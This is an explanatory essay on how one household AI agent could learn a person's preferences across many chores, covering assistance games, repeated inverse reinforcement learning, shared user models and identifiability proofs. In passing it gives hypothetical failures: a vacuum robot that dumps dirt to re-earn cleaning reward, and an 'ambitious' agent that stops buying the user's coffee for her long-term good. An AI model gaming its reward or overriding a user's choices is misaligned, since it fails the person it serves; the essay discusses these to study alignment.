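# Value alignment across many tasks: can one agent learn a person's preferences once and use them in every chore?

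## From single-purpose machines to an agent that must know its user

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it acts for want, rather than a designer's written approximation of it. Much of the discussion concerns one system with one job. A household robot or software assistant that does many jobs for the same person raises the further question of whether what it learns about her in one job helps with the next.

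The simplest domestic robots do not learn their owners' preferences at all. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, uses the Roomba vacuum as an example. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba only executes a procedure that they expect to work most of the time. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the machine smears it around the living room. The designers put nothing in the machine to represent the owner, so this failure is not a misunderstanding of what she wants.

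Conn then imagined a domestic robot of the late 2020s. Its owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the cat. The robot is a capable cook, but it doesn't know that the cat matters more to its owner as a pet than as food, and improving its cooking would not teach it that.

The forecast looks fairly good for robots' skill at chores, but less so for their knowledge of the home. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid making a burger from start to finish and then cleaning up. Tau also rents out cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, and remote technicians supervise them, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The company's chief executive said that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that mostly humans direct that part.

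Robot vacuums have advanced since 2016. The models in BGR's *9 Robot Vacuum Upgrades That Just Work* map the home, steer around socks and toys, and accept no-go zones the owner draws on the map. One machine in BGR's *5 Unexpected Features You Might Find On Your Robot Vacuum* has an arm and can carry the owner's flip-flops to a place she chooses. The instruction "clean" is not enough for that machine, because the owner decides where her flip-flops belong. In The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*, Jianghao Huo, home-robot technology chief at the vacuum maker Dreame, described a much broader aim of one robot for "cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping". Such a machine would be a general-purpose agent, meaning one system that chooses actions across many tasks for the same person.

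### Rewards, policies and the morning coffee

Researchers usually describe a chore as a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning. At each moment the world is in some state (kettle cold, cup empty). The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, possibly partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

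A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Writing a reward function is harder than it sounds. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, for ever.

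In symbols, a Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting distribution μ, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function Y(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy from a given starting state is its expected discounted reward:

V = (1 − γ) · E[Y(s₁) + γ·Y(s₂) + γ²·Y(s₃) + …]

Planning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a person's behaviour. This inference assumes that the person acts optimally or nearly optimally, and even then, many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour.

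Suppose the method succeeds anyway, and a robot that watches someone's mornings correctly infers that she values coffee highly. If it adopts her reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, described such a robot washing its own face and then trying to drink the coffee. A sensible robot would get the coffee ready while the person washes her face. The solution is to give the robot a fixed objective of maximizing reward *for the person*, and let it get better at that objective as it learns what she values.

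Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors built this repair into a model they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the basic form of what researchers now call an assistance game. A human H and a robot R both see the state s, choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and receive the same reward r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human cares about. She knows θ, but the robot has only a prior, a spread of probabilities over the values θ might take, which it revises as it watches her. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Conn that what people ask for is evidence of what they want and "not ground truth". On that view, a request for a high-protein dinner should shift the robot's beliefs about dinner without settling whether it may cook the cat.

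In this model, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the human also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a toy example. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that reads this as an expert's choice concludes that θ is below one half, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 0.02 less, but the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and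 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

What the robot can learn from an action depends on what the person would have done had her preferences been different, a feature that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats as distinctive of assistance games. A person who knows that her household agent is learning from her can therefore teach it efficiently, but if she has forgotten this or never knew it, she may send signals that she does not intend.

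The 2016 paper also shows that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its current belief about θ. In the model, then, even a robot that works for someone for years needs to keep only its current belief about θ, not a record of their past behaviour. This assumes that θ never changes and that the robot updates its belief without error, and neither assumption is safe in a real home. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool.

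*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that these models assume a person has a reward function to find. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no common scale exists on which to trade one against another, and the robot has no true function to be uncertain about. This objection seems weightier for life's large choices than for chores, where people trade tidiness against time every day. The paper also raises a concern more relevant to chores, which is that a reward function inferred in one environment may stop applying once the AI system has changed that environment. For example, someone may live on ready meals because she has no time to cook. If an agent inferred that she prefers ready meals, that conclusion would no longer hold once the agent could cook for her.

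### One person and three chores

Suppose Ruth lives alone with her cat, and a single agent makes her breakfast, tidies her flat and does her shopping. How much of what the agent learns while making breakfast should it use when shopping?

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply a way to write this down. They had in mind someone going through a working day, getting coffee, driving to the office, dealing with co-workers. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings to all of them the same concern for health, money, and moral and legal principles. They therefore split the reward in two. In task t, what Ruth wants is

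Yₜ = θ + Rₜ

where θ is the part that stays the same in every task, her shared preferences, and Rₜ is the task reward, the part that belongs to the chore at hand. (Here θ is narrower than in the assistance game above, where it covered everything the person privately knows about the reward.) Their own illustration is a self-driving car: Rₜ rewards parking in the space, while θ covers courtesy to others, and a car that looks only at Rₜ may park neatly and box in its neighbours.

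For Ruth the split might look like this.

| Chore | Task reward Rₜ | What θ adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Porridge and coffee on the table by half past seven | No nuts, because of an allergy; quiet before seven; yesterday's fruit before today's |
| Tidying | Clear floor, dishes in the cupboard, a sofa free to sit on | No half-full jars in the bin; private letters stay private; no cat behind a closed cupboard door |
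| Shopping | Everything on the list in the flat by Friday | No nuts; modest spending; no more fresh food than one person will eat |

All three rows share the same θ but differ in which parts of it matter. Ruth's dislike of waste matters in every row, though it concerns old fruit in the first, jars in the second and quantities in the third. An agent that has stored "use the older fruit first" has learned something about breakfast, but to do better at the shops it needs the more general preference behind that habit.

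The same sum applies to the cat story. Suppose cooking the cat earns a task reward of 0.6 for its protein, plain pasta earns 0.3, and losing the cat counts for −1 under θ. An agent that maximises Rₜ alone cooks the cat. Adding θ lowers the cat's total to −0.4 and leaves the pasta at 0.3, so an agent that maximises θ + Rₜ boils the pasta.

Amin and colleagues make the agent's job easier by giving it Rₜ, so that only θ is hidden. In real chores, the agent is not told Rₜ. If Ruth clears the kitchen table one evening, she may like bare surfaces (θ), or she may have guests coming (Rₜ). If the agent wrongly attributes this to guests, it misses a chance of carry-over, the correct use in one task of what it learned about the person in another. If it wrongly attributes this to her general taste, it will clear away a half-finished jigsaw the following week. That error is over-application, the use of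 a learned preference in a task where it does not hold.

### Facts, preferences and prohibitions

An agent's user model is everything it stores or infers about one person, which includes more than θ. At least three kinds of knowledge might carry over from chore to chore, and each goes wrong in a different way.

Facts about the home are the most obviously reusable. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a humanoid robot to OpenAI's GPT Astra and gave it a lasting memory of the rooms it had seen. When asked to fetch some medicine that was out of view, the robot used stored images to find it. In the notation above, such facts belong to the environment's states and transition probabilities rather than to θ. Amin and colleagues assume the agent already knows these, but in a real flat it has to learn them, and they go out of date. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* notes that a home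 "is constantly changing", as when the owner buys new pots or moves the furniture. Such errors often become obvious quickly, though, for example when the agent opens the drawer and the medicine isn't there.

An agent can know a person's current preference and still go wrong by applying it to chores it doesn't cover. If Ruth buys the cheapest washing-up liquid, it doesn't follow that she wants the cheapest cat food, still less the smallest portion of porridge. An empty drawer can show the agent that it was wrong about where something is kept, but only Ruth can correct this kind of mistake, and she may not bother if the annoyance is small.

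Standing prohibitions are hard to learn by watching, because a person's behaviour doesn't show that they are following a rule. Ruth never buys nuts, but neither do many people who merely dislike them. The difference matters when the shop has run out of her usual muesli and the agent must pick another. She will probably have to state the rule, and the form in which she states it may tie it to one machine. For example, a no-go zone around the cat's bowl is a region on a vacuum's map. The map doesn't record the reason for the zone, so it doesn't settle whether a tidying arm may reach over the line. In the sum θ + Rₜ, a prohibition is also only a large negative number, which a large enough task reward will outweigh. People who say "never" generally mean it regardless of the reward, so an agent may need to hold some rules outside the sum, as limits on what it may do at all.

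### Counting the mistakes

Amin and colleagues also give a definition of success that suits the household. For each task the agent proposes a policy. Its loss is the gap between the value of the best policy for that task and the value of the agent's own, with both measured by what the person really wants:

ℓₜ = V(best policy) − V(agent's policy), under θ + Rₜ

If the loss is below a small tolerance ε, the person is satisfied and nothing happens. If it is larger, the agent has made a mistake, and she shows it what she would have done. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the best possible breakfast is worth 0.8 to Ruth, a breakfast worth 0.75 is not a mistake because the loss is only 0.05. Muesli with hazelnuts is a mistake because its loss is greater than 0.1.

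Ruth only has to signal "fine" or "not fine", which is realistic. The authors add that a poor policy she fails to notice arguably should not count. That is reasonable for lukewarm coffee but less so for an agent that overspends slightly every week. A count also gives cold toast and a cooked cat the same weight once both exceed ε. The usual alternative is regret, which adds up the size of the shortfalls. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses regret to score repeated rounds between a human and an assistant. It compares the reward they collect with a set fraction of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned.

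Both measures concern what the person wants, but most robot trials measure something else. Figure, a maker of humanoids, tested its Helix 2.5 system on picking up toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the system. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports that 56% of attempts were fully completed. That rate measures skill in unfamiliar rooms, where dropping a towel is a failure of grip regardless of who lives there.

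Now suppose that the agent has made Ruth's breakfast and tidied her flat for two months, lately without complaint, and she asks it to do the shopping for the first time. We can test whether what it learned about her helps by comparing its mistakes over the first ten trips with those of an identical agent that has never met her. If the experienced agent makes fewer mistakes, some knowledge of Ruth has carried over, and if it makes more, it has over-applied what it learned. If the two do equally badly, nothing has carried over, since an agent can make a flawless breakfast by copying her routine without knowing why she follows it. We also want to know whether the number of mistakes keeps falling as she adds a fourth chore and a tenth, over months in which her home and her habits also change.

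## Arguments for one agent that knows the user and for separate tools

If Ruth's agent shops better because it has made her breakfast, she has a reason to let one agent do everything. She could also buy a breakfast machine, a tidying robot and a shopping app, and let each learn about her from scratch. Which is better depends on how much of what an agent learns in one chore is useful in another, and on what happens when it wrongly assumes that a preference applies to both.

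### What one agent saves

The simplest argument for one agent is that Ruth doesn't have to repeat herself. She mentions her nut allergy once, and the agent avoids nuts when it makes breakfast and when it shops. With separate machines, she has to tell each one and remember which she has told. She has the same problem when her preferences change. If she gives up coffee, the breakfast machine may stop making it while the shopping app keeps buying it.

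Besides being convenient, a single agent can learn prohibitions more accurately. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The paper's method infers such rules from high-reward behaviour that an expert avoided. Demonstrations of a single task usually fit too many possible rules, so the method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. If Ruth never opens the top cupboard while making breakfast, a breakfast machine might conclude that the cupboard is off limits. An agent that also watches her put the shopping away will see her open it. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations from several tasks to get more precise rules, and report that this works in simulated control tasks. If it works in kitchens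 too, a machine that sees only one chore may be unable to learn some prohibitions properly, however long it watches.

One agent can also resolve conflicts between chores. Suppose Ruth is asleep on the sofa with a cold when the floor is due for vacuuming. A separate vacuuming tool would start on schedule, but an agent that knows she is asleep can fold the laundry first. Other conflicts are harder to notice. The shopping app buys fresh fruit because it is on the list, the breakfast machine serves the fresh fruit because it tastes better, and last week's fruit rots. Each machine does its own job well, but together they waste food, which Ruth hates.

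### Counting the lessons

A simple example shows how much less one agent could have to learn. Suppose Ruth has eight chores. Ten of her preferences matter in all of them, and each chore has two more of its own. Eight separate tools would each have to learn 12 preferences, for a total of 96. One agent would learn the ten shared preferences once and two more for each chore, for a total of 26.

Now suppose that four of the ten only look general. Ruth's attitude to price, for example, is different for washing-up liquid, cat food and birthday presents. The agent then has to learn six preferences once and six things in each chore, or 54 in total.

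| | All 10 hold in every chore | 4 of the 10 depend on the chore |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate tools | 8 × (10 + 2) = 96 | 8 × (10 + 2) = 96 |
| One agent | 10 + (8 × 2) = 26 | 6 + 8 × (4 + 2) = 54 |

The agent doesn't know in advance which four preferences vary. If it applies all ten from the first chore to the other seven, it can get four wrong in each, making up to 28 errors. The figure of 54 includes the lessons that correct these errors but not the errors themselves, such as Ruth getting the wrong cat food before she can object.

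The single agent saves 42 lessons and makes 28 errors of this kind, so it is the better choice unless each error is more than 1.5 times as bad for Ruth as an ordinary lesson. This threshold is the number of preferences that really hold everywhere divided by the number that only seem to, here 6 divided by 4, so it doesn't depend on the number of chores. If only three of the ten preferences held everywhere, the threshold would drop to about 0.43, and the single agent could easily be the worse choice.

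A new tool can also buy the wrong cat food while it learns what Ruth likes. But it has a reason to ask her, because it has no information about her taste, while an agent that believes she always buys the cheapest has no reason to ask.

The example also favors the single agent by assuming that every tool needs all ten preferences. Ruth's tidying robot has little need to know what she likes in porridge. If each tool needed only five of the ten, the separate tools would have 56 things to learn instead of 96, and the single agent would still have 26.

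### How far to generalize, and how deep

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a model of someone's preferences in one context is unlikely to hold in others. They accept a numerical reward for buying groceries, because people readily weigh quality against cost there, but they dispute what the number means. The ratings that train such models usually come from questions like "How well does this robot achieve its goal?", so they measure one kind of performance, not what is good for the person as a whole. A model trained on Ruth's ratings of shopping trips learns what makes a good shopping trip but very little about how she wants her letters handled.

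One fix is to learn a separate model for each value and let the weights change with the context. Thrift would then count heavily for washing-up liquid and lightly for cat food, and Ruth could switch between contexts by choosing a mode. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for a system with a bounded scope, but they describe it as solving several narrow problems and combining the answers. That may be good enough for eight household chores, and it is roughly what the agent with 54 things to learn does.

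For assistants with a wider scope, they propose a different target, the norms that fit the assistant's role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, and it doesn't extrapolate from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose without pretending to know the best option. It also respects other people's preferences.

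Many entries in the table of Ruth's three chores follow from such norms, without any learning about Ruth. Anyone who tidies for a living leaves private letters alone, and a hired cook would not need telling about the cat. If three of the ten shared preferences are of this sort, designers can build them into every tool. The separate tools then have 72 things left to learn and the single agent 23, so the gap shrinks from 70 to 49. Role norms therefore help separate tools the most. But a tool cannot infer from them that Ruth wants quiet before seven, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Their argument limits what an agent should do with its knowledge of Ruth, but does not show that it should know less. In the cat-food case, the norm against unwarranted extrapolation would require the agent to ask first.

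Their point about changing preferences is a more direct argument against a single agent. People's preferences change as they learn and reflect, but also as they get used to whatever is available. An agent that tries to satisfy Ruth's current preferences may change them, and there is no agreed test for which changes are legitimate. An agent that chooses her food, arranges her rooms and answers her mail has many more opportunities to change her preferences than a vacuum cleaner does.

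*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses how deeply an agent should learn a person's values. An ambitious learner works out what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if she died tomorrow. It might pursue goals quite different from hers for months or years because they serve her deeper values better. A narrow learner picks up the goals she is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes, but only ones she would recognize as mistakes.

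Suppose both kinds of agent notice that Ruth drinks a lot of coffee. The ambitious one might decide that she really wants a long life and stop buying coffee for her. The narrow one buys the coffee and perhaps points out that she already has two packets.

This distinction is separate from the one between one agent and many tools, because an agent can do all eight chores and remain narrow in every one. Combining chores does push the agent somewhat towards ambition, since weighing Ruth's sleep against her clean floor requires some idea of how much each matters to her. For most household conflicts, her past choices should be enough to decide, without a theory of what makes her life good.

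Christiano considers the ambitious approach very hard. He doubts that there is always a unified fact about what a person wants, and he doesn't know how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. He also acknowledges that narrow learning might fall short, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better plans than people do, and correcting only recognizable errors would leave most of that benefit unused.

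His defence is that narrow goals cover more than they seem to. They include staying in control of one's AI systems and understanding better what one wants, and an assistant could help with both. It could also correct errors in a person's deliberation without knowing what the person should conclude. This seems right in Ruth's case, at least on a small scale, because an agent with no view on what she should do with her life can still free two hours a day for her to think about it.

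### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to building a single agent at all. He is writing about AI on a far larger scale than a household would use, including AI that exceeds human abilities in every field. He expects such abilities to come from many services, meaning tasks performed for a client, each with a bounded purpose and limits on its resources and side effects. Some services would coordinate others, some would develop new ones, and together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could.

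According to Drexler, packing all of a person's goals into one agent makes none of the practical problems easier, and getting breakfast right is just as hard as before. It also gives the agent more room to do harm, because one set of goals must motivate all the useful tasks and nothing else. With separate services, developers can test each part by itself, including a part that predicts what people prefer, and can set services to check one another's work. In Ruth's case, a budgeting service could flag an odd order from the shopping service before any money is spent.

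Separate tools also keep a mistake in one chore from spreading to others. If the shopping app wrongly infers that Ruth is short of money, she gets cheap food for a while. A single agent that made the same mistake might also turn down the heating and decline a dinner invitation.

Drexler expects unintended and perverse interactions among services to be routine, and the rotting fruit is a domestic example. His proposal includes a service that coordinates the rest and gives the user a seamless interface to them. To deal with the afternoon nap, that coordinator would have to know that Ruth is asleep, that noise bothers her, and that guests arriving at four make the floor urgent. This is much of what the single agent knew about her, so dividing the work into services changes where knowledge of the user is held without removing the need for it.

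### One formalism for both

In 2021 Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether the assistance game was meant for learning one specific task, such as designing a good computer processor, or for an AI that learns "everything I care about". Hadfield-Menell answered that it covers both. In the model, the person's reward function is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in what the robot can do, where it is likely to be, and some of its starting assumptions about which features of the world matter.

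A robot that can only design circuits gains nothing by finding out how its owner feels about noise, so its best policy is to learn about processors, even if nobody tells it to stay narrow. But a robot that may work in many environments has reason to learn about the person's objectives in general.

The same reasoning applies in Ruth's kitchen, where the agent has noticed that she eats the older fruit first and could ask her why. Suppose the question would cause her 1 unit of annoyance, and the answer is worth 0.4 units in every chore where waste matters. A machine that will only ever make breakfast should not ask, because 0.4 is less than the annoyance. An agent that will also tidy and shop should ask, because the answer is worth 1.2 units across the three chores.

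This works only if the agent's expectations about its future work are right. Ruth added shopping after two months. A machine that expected only to make breakfast would have had no reason to ask about the fruit, or to keep the answer if she volunteered it. Hadfield-Menell warned against presuming from a simple analysis that a task is narrow. He also blamed many failures on missing features. If a vacuum's designers gave it no way to represent noise, it cannot learn that Ruth minds noise, however often she complains. Filan added that a learner can recover from starting probabilities that are off by a factor of two, but not from having left out the true answer. Tools designed for one chore are more exposed to this problem because their designers have less reason to include features that matter elsewhere.

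Hadfield-Menell had addressed Drexler's proposal two years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). He described AI services as one strategy for learning and implementation within his framework. When the interviewer suggested that the framework therefore subsumes the alternatives, he said this was "not quite right" and that it offers a way to compare them and see which mistakes each is vulnerable to. He also said he was biased towards his own research area.

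In the framework's idealized model, a single agent can never do worse than separate tools with the same abilities, because it could ignore what it learned in other chores and act as they would. Any advantage of separate tools must come from things the model leaves out, such as faulty inference, goals that are hard to test and preferences that change. Drexler and Zhi-Xuan worry about these very problems. Hadfield-Menell's answer is convincing as a theoretical claim, but it gives Ruth little help in deciding what to buy.

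### Separate tools that consult one user model

Ruth could also keep her three machines and connect them to a single user model. Drexler comes close to this design. He points out that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task. For example, a translation system benefits from knowing about sport, chemistry and human motives, but it only translates. Bounded services could similarly draw on a broad model of what people approve of, learned from sources such as news, fiction and law. If the model predicts that someone will care about an action but can't predict whether they will approve, the service can ask them. But Drexler's model describes people in general, so while it would rule out cooking the cat, Ruth would still have to supply the rule about quiet before seven.

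*ShareMem*, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), lets agents that serve different users pool their experience of how to do tasks, but keeps each user's preferences in a separate store. Ruth's vacuum could learn from other households how to get cat hair out of a rug and use her stored preferences to choose when to do it.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) argues that the person should hold this store herself, in a form she can inspect and take to whatever AI system she uses next. Ruth could then replace her vacuum without training the new one. Inspection also matters because the information an assistant most needs, about goals, habits, health and money, is what people are least willing to give to services they cannot inspect, as *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) notes.

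*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) tested the middle design on software assistants. One agent recorded a user's lasting preferences, a second recorded the user's current work, and a third answered questions. A central layer selected which records to show the third agent. The questions were deliberately vague, such as what to focus on next, so a good answer had to draw on the records. The experiment included 150 trials for each combination of three language models and four memory designs, or 1,800 in total. A separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

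With GPT-4o as the assistant, answers scored 4.69 for their use of the user's profile under the shared design and 1.05 when memory was private to each agent. The low score is unsurprising because the assistant could not see the profile. The shared design did about as well as putting every record into the prompt, which scored 4.61, and it took 7.5 seconds per answer instead of 19.2. On one of the other two models, the shared design did slightly worse than the full prompt.

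The fourth design shows that a common store is not enough by itself. It fetched whichever records most resembled the question, and it scored 3.84 for using the current work but only 1.84 for using the profile, because the vague questions looked more like notes about work than notes about the person. A human rater who checked a small sample scored this design higher than the automatic judge did. A shopping app could fail Ruth in the same way, because the request "get some muesli" doesn't look much like the record "allergic to nuts".

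All the users in this experiment were synthetic, and assistants earned higher scores for using the profile. The test therefore could not detect when an assistant applied a preference where it didn't belong, which is the single agent's most damaging error in the toy case.

This design keeps most of the savings of a single agent. Together, the connected tools have the same 26 or 54 things to learn as the single agent, and Ruth can make a correction in one place. Prohibitions also carry over, provided every tool checks the store before acting and the store records the reason for each rule, which the vacuum's map did not do.

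With a shared user model, each tool keeps its bounded job, and developers can test the model separately. But the design loses some containment. A fault in the vacuum's route planning stays in the vacuum, while a false entry about Ruth's finances reaches every machine she owns. If she can read the user model, she at least has a chance of finding the entry and deleting it.

Clashes between chores remain the best argument for a more unified system. If the vacuum and the washing machine both read that Ruth is asleep, both will wait, and both may start up the moment she wakes and picks up the phone. Each tool can look up what she wants in the store, but not what the other is about to do. If her guests are due at four, something also has to decide whether to wake her at three or let her receive them in a dirty flat. A coordinator that can make that decision, and can start and stop the tools, is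 close to being a single agent, although Ruth can still replace its parts one at a time.

Zhi-Xuan's objection applies to every arrangement that pools knowledge of Ruth, because a shared store can over-generalize as easily as a single agent can. The wording of the store's entries may matter more than the number of machines that read them. If an entry says "Ruth is thrifty", the shopping app will draw the wrong conclusion about cat food. If it says "Ruth bought the cheapest washing-up liquid four times", the app has no answer about cat food and can ask her.

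## What can be proved about learning a person's preferences over many tasks

Ruth may have bought four bottles of the cheapest washing-up liquid because she is thrifty, because she thinks all washing-up liquid is the same, or because the shop puts the cheap brand at eye level. Theorists study a precise version of this ambiguity, called the identifiability problem. They ask whether any amount of observed behaviour would be enough for an agent to single out a person's true reward function.

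### Why one task is not enough

An agent can't determine a person's preferences by watching her do a single task. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever she does. Other wrong reward functions are harder to rule out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes someone who always takes the shortest path to square x of a grid. She may value only x, or, if her route passes through square y, she may also value y a little. Watching her walk the same grid again doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same route. Moving the walls can help, because if she goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, she must value y.

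The timing of rewards causes a further ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem that the optimal behaviour in an environment stays the same when Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)] is added to the reward. Here Φ is any function of the state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. No amount of data from that environment can therefore reveal the change. Suppose Ruth lays the table every morning before she eats. The agent can't tell whether she likes a laid table or only wants the breakfast that follows, and the difference matters on a day when she eats out.

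Amin and colleagues separate the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. They call two reward functions θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every task reward R. An agent that confused two equivalent functions would never act wrongly because of it. The authors prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant:

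θ(s) − θ′(s) = c for every state s

Adding a constant to θ makes no difference to Ruth's choices, because she would receive it whatever she did. Conversely, suppose that θ − θ′ is larger in one state than in another. In a task with R = −θ′, someone whose preferences are θ′ gets zero everywhere and is indifferent, while someone whose preferences are θ strictly prefers the first state. A choice between those states tells the two people apart.

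The task reward also fixes the scale. Amin and Singh's 2016 model had no task reward, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number changed nothing, and (1, 2, 3, 4) represented the same preferences as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A task reward of known size gives the agent a unit for measuring a person's preferences. If 0.6 units of extra cleanliness are just enough to make Ruth put up with noise, the noise lowers her reward by 0.6 units.

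### When the agent chooses the tasks

Observing the person in all possible tasks would reveal her preferences up to a constant, so the remaining question is how many tasks the agent needs. Amin and colleagues first consider the case where the agent designs the tasks. In each state of their artificial environment, the person can stay or move to a reference state where the total reward is zero. She stays if the state's total reward, θ + R, is positive.

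Suppose noise at night is worth −0.6 to Ruth, and the agent knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1. The agent gives her noisy jobs with different task rewards and watches whether she carries on or stops.

| Task | R for noisy work | θ + R | Ruth | Range left for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | stops | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | stops | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | carries on | −0.75 to −0.5 |
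| 4 | 0.625 | 0.025 | carries on | −0.625 to −0.5 |

Each task reward cancels the midpoint of the remaining range, so each answer halves the range. If the agent uses the midpoint as its estimate, the error after k tasks is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below 0.01 after seven tasks. Reducing the error to at most ε takes O(log(1/ε)) tasks.

The number of tasks needed doesn't depend on how many states there are. Ruth's demonstration includes a stay-or-leave decision for every state the task might start in, so the agent can set a different task reward in each state and run all the searches in parallel. If her flat has 1,000 states, seven tasks are still enough, but each demonstration then contains 1,000 decisions, so the number of tasks doesn't measure Ruth's effort.

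The 2016 method changes where actions lead instead of using task rewards. The agent first finds the person's best and worst states by a knockout tournament between pairs of states. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the person switches give the state's value. With d states, this takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments, because a larger tournament has more rounds.

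A household agent can't rearrange Ruth's world that freely. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an agent that must pick from a fixed list of environments. The agent next tries whichever environment is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this strategy rules out almost as much as the best possible one, with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. In their simulations of 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even the best of their many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on some square.

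*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent version. The learner cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then picks those that most reduce its uncertainty. The guarantee covers transfer to any new dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

A real agent has a little of this freedom. It could run a crude binary search on how much Ruth minds noise by letting her choose between the dishwasher's quick, noisy programme and its slow, quiet one on several nights, with more or fewer clean plates left in the cupboard.

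### When the tasks come from outside

Ruth's tasks usually arise from her daily life. Amin and colleagues model this by letting "nature" choose the tasks in any order, including the worst order for the agent.

The agent now describes each option by d features, which are numbers for things like noise, waste and cost. An option with features x is worth (θ + R)·x to Ruth, which is the sum of each feature times its weight. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible values for θ and repeats four steps.

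1. Guess: take the centre c of the ellipsoid as the estimate of θ.
2. Act: choose the option x that is best under c + R.
3. Be corrected: if the loss is above Ruth's tolerance ε, she shows the option x* that she would have chosen.
4. Cut: discard the half of the ellipsoid that fits her correction worse than the centre does, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around the other half.

Take two features, noise at night (worth −0.6 to Ruth) and waste (worth −0.8), with ε = 0.1. The agent starts with a circle of possible θ centred at zero for both features, and uses the centre as its guess. It has to clean the floor late in the evening. Vacuuming makes one unit of noise and has a task reward of 0.3, while sweeping scores zero. The agent values vacuuming at 0.3, so it vacuums. Vacuuming is worth −0.3 to Ruth, so the loss is 0.3 and she shows the agent that she would have swept. The agent discards every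 θ in which noise has a positive value. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half-circle is centred at −0.47 for noise and still at zero for waste, so the agent sweeps next time.

The cut never removes the true θ, because the task reward cancels. Ruth's option beats the agent's by more than ε under the true reward, while the agent chose x because it looked at least as good under the guess:

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε

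(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε, so θ is in the half that the agent keeps.

The proof then compares volumes. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. By a standard result from linear programming, each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). But the volume can't shrink to nothing, because any θ′ that a cut removes differs from the true θ by more than ε/2 in at least one feature. A small neighbourhood of θ therefore survives every cut, and it always has room for a ball of radius ε/4. If M is the number of mistakes, then

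M / (2(d + 1)) ≤ d · ln(4√d / ε)

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

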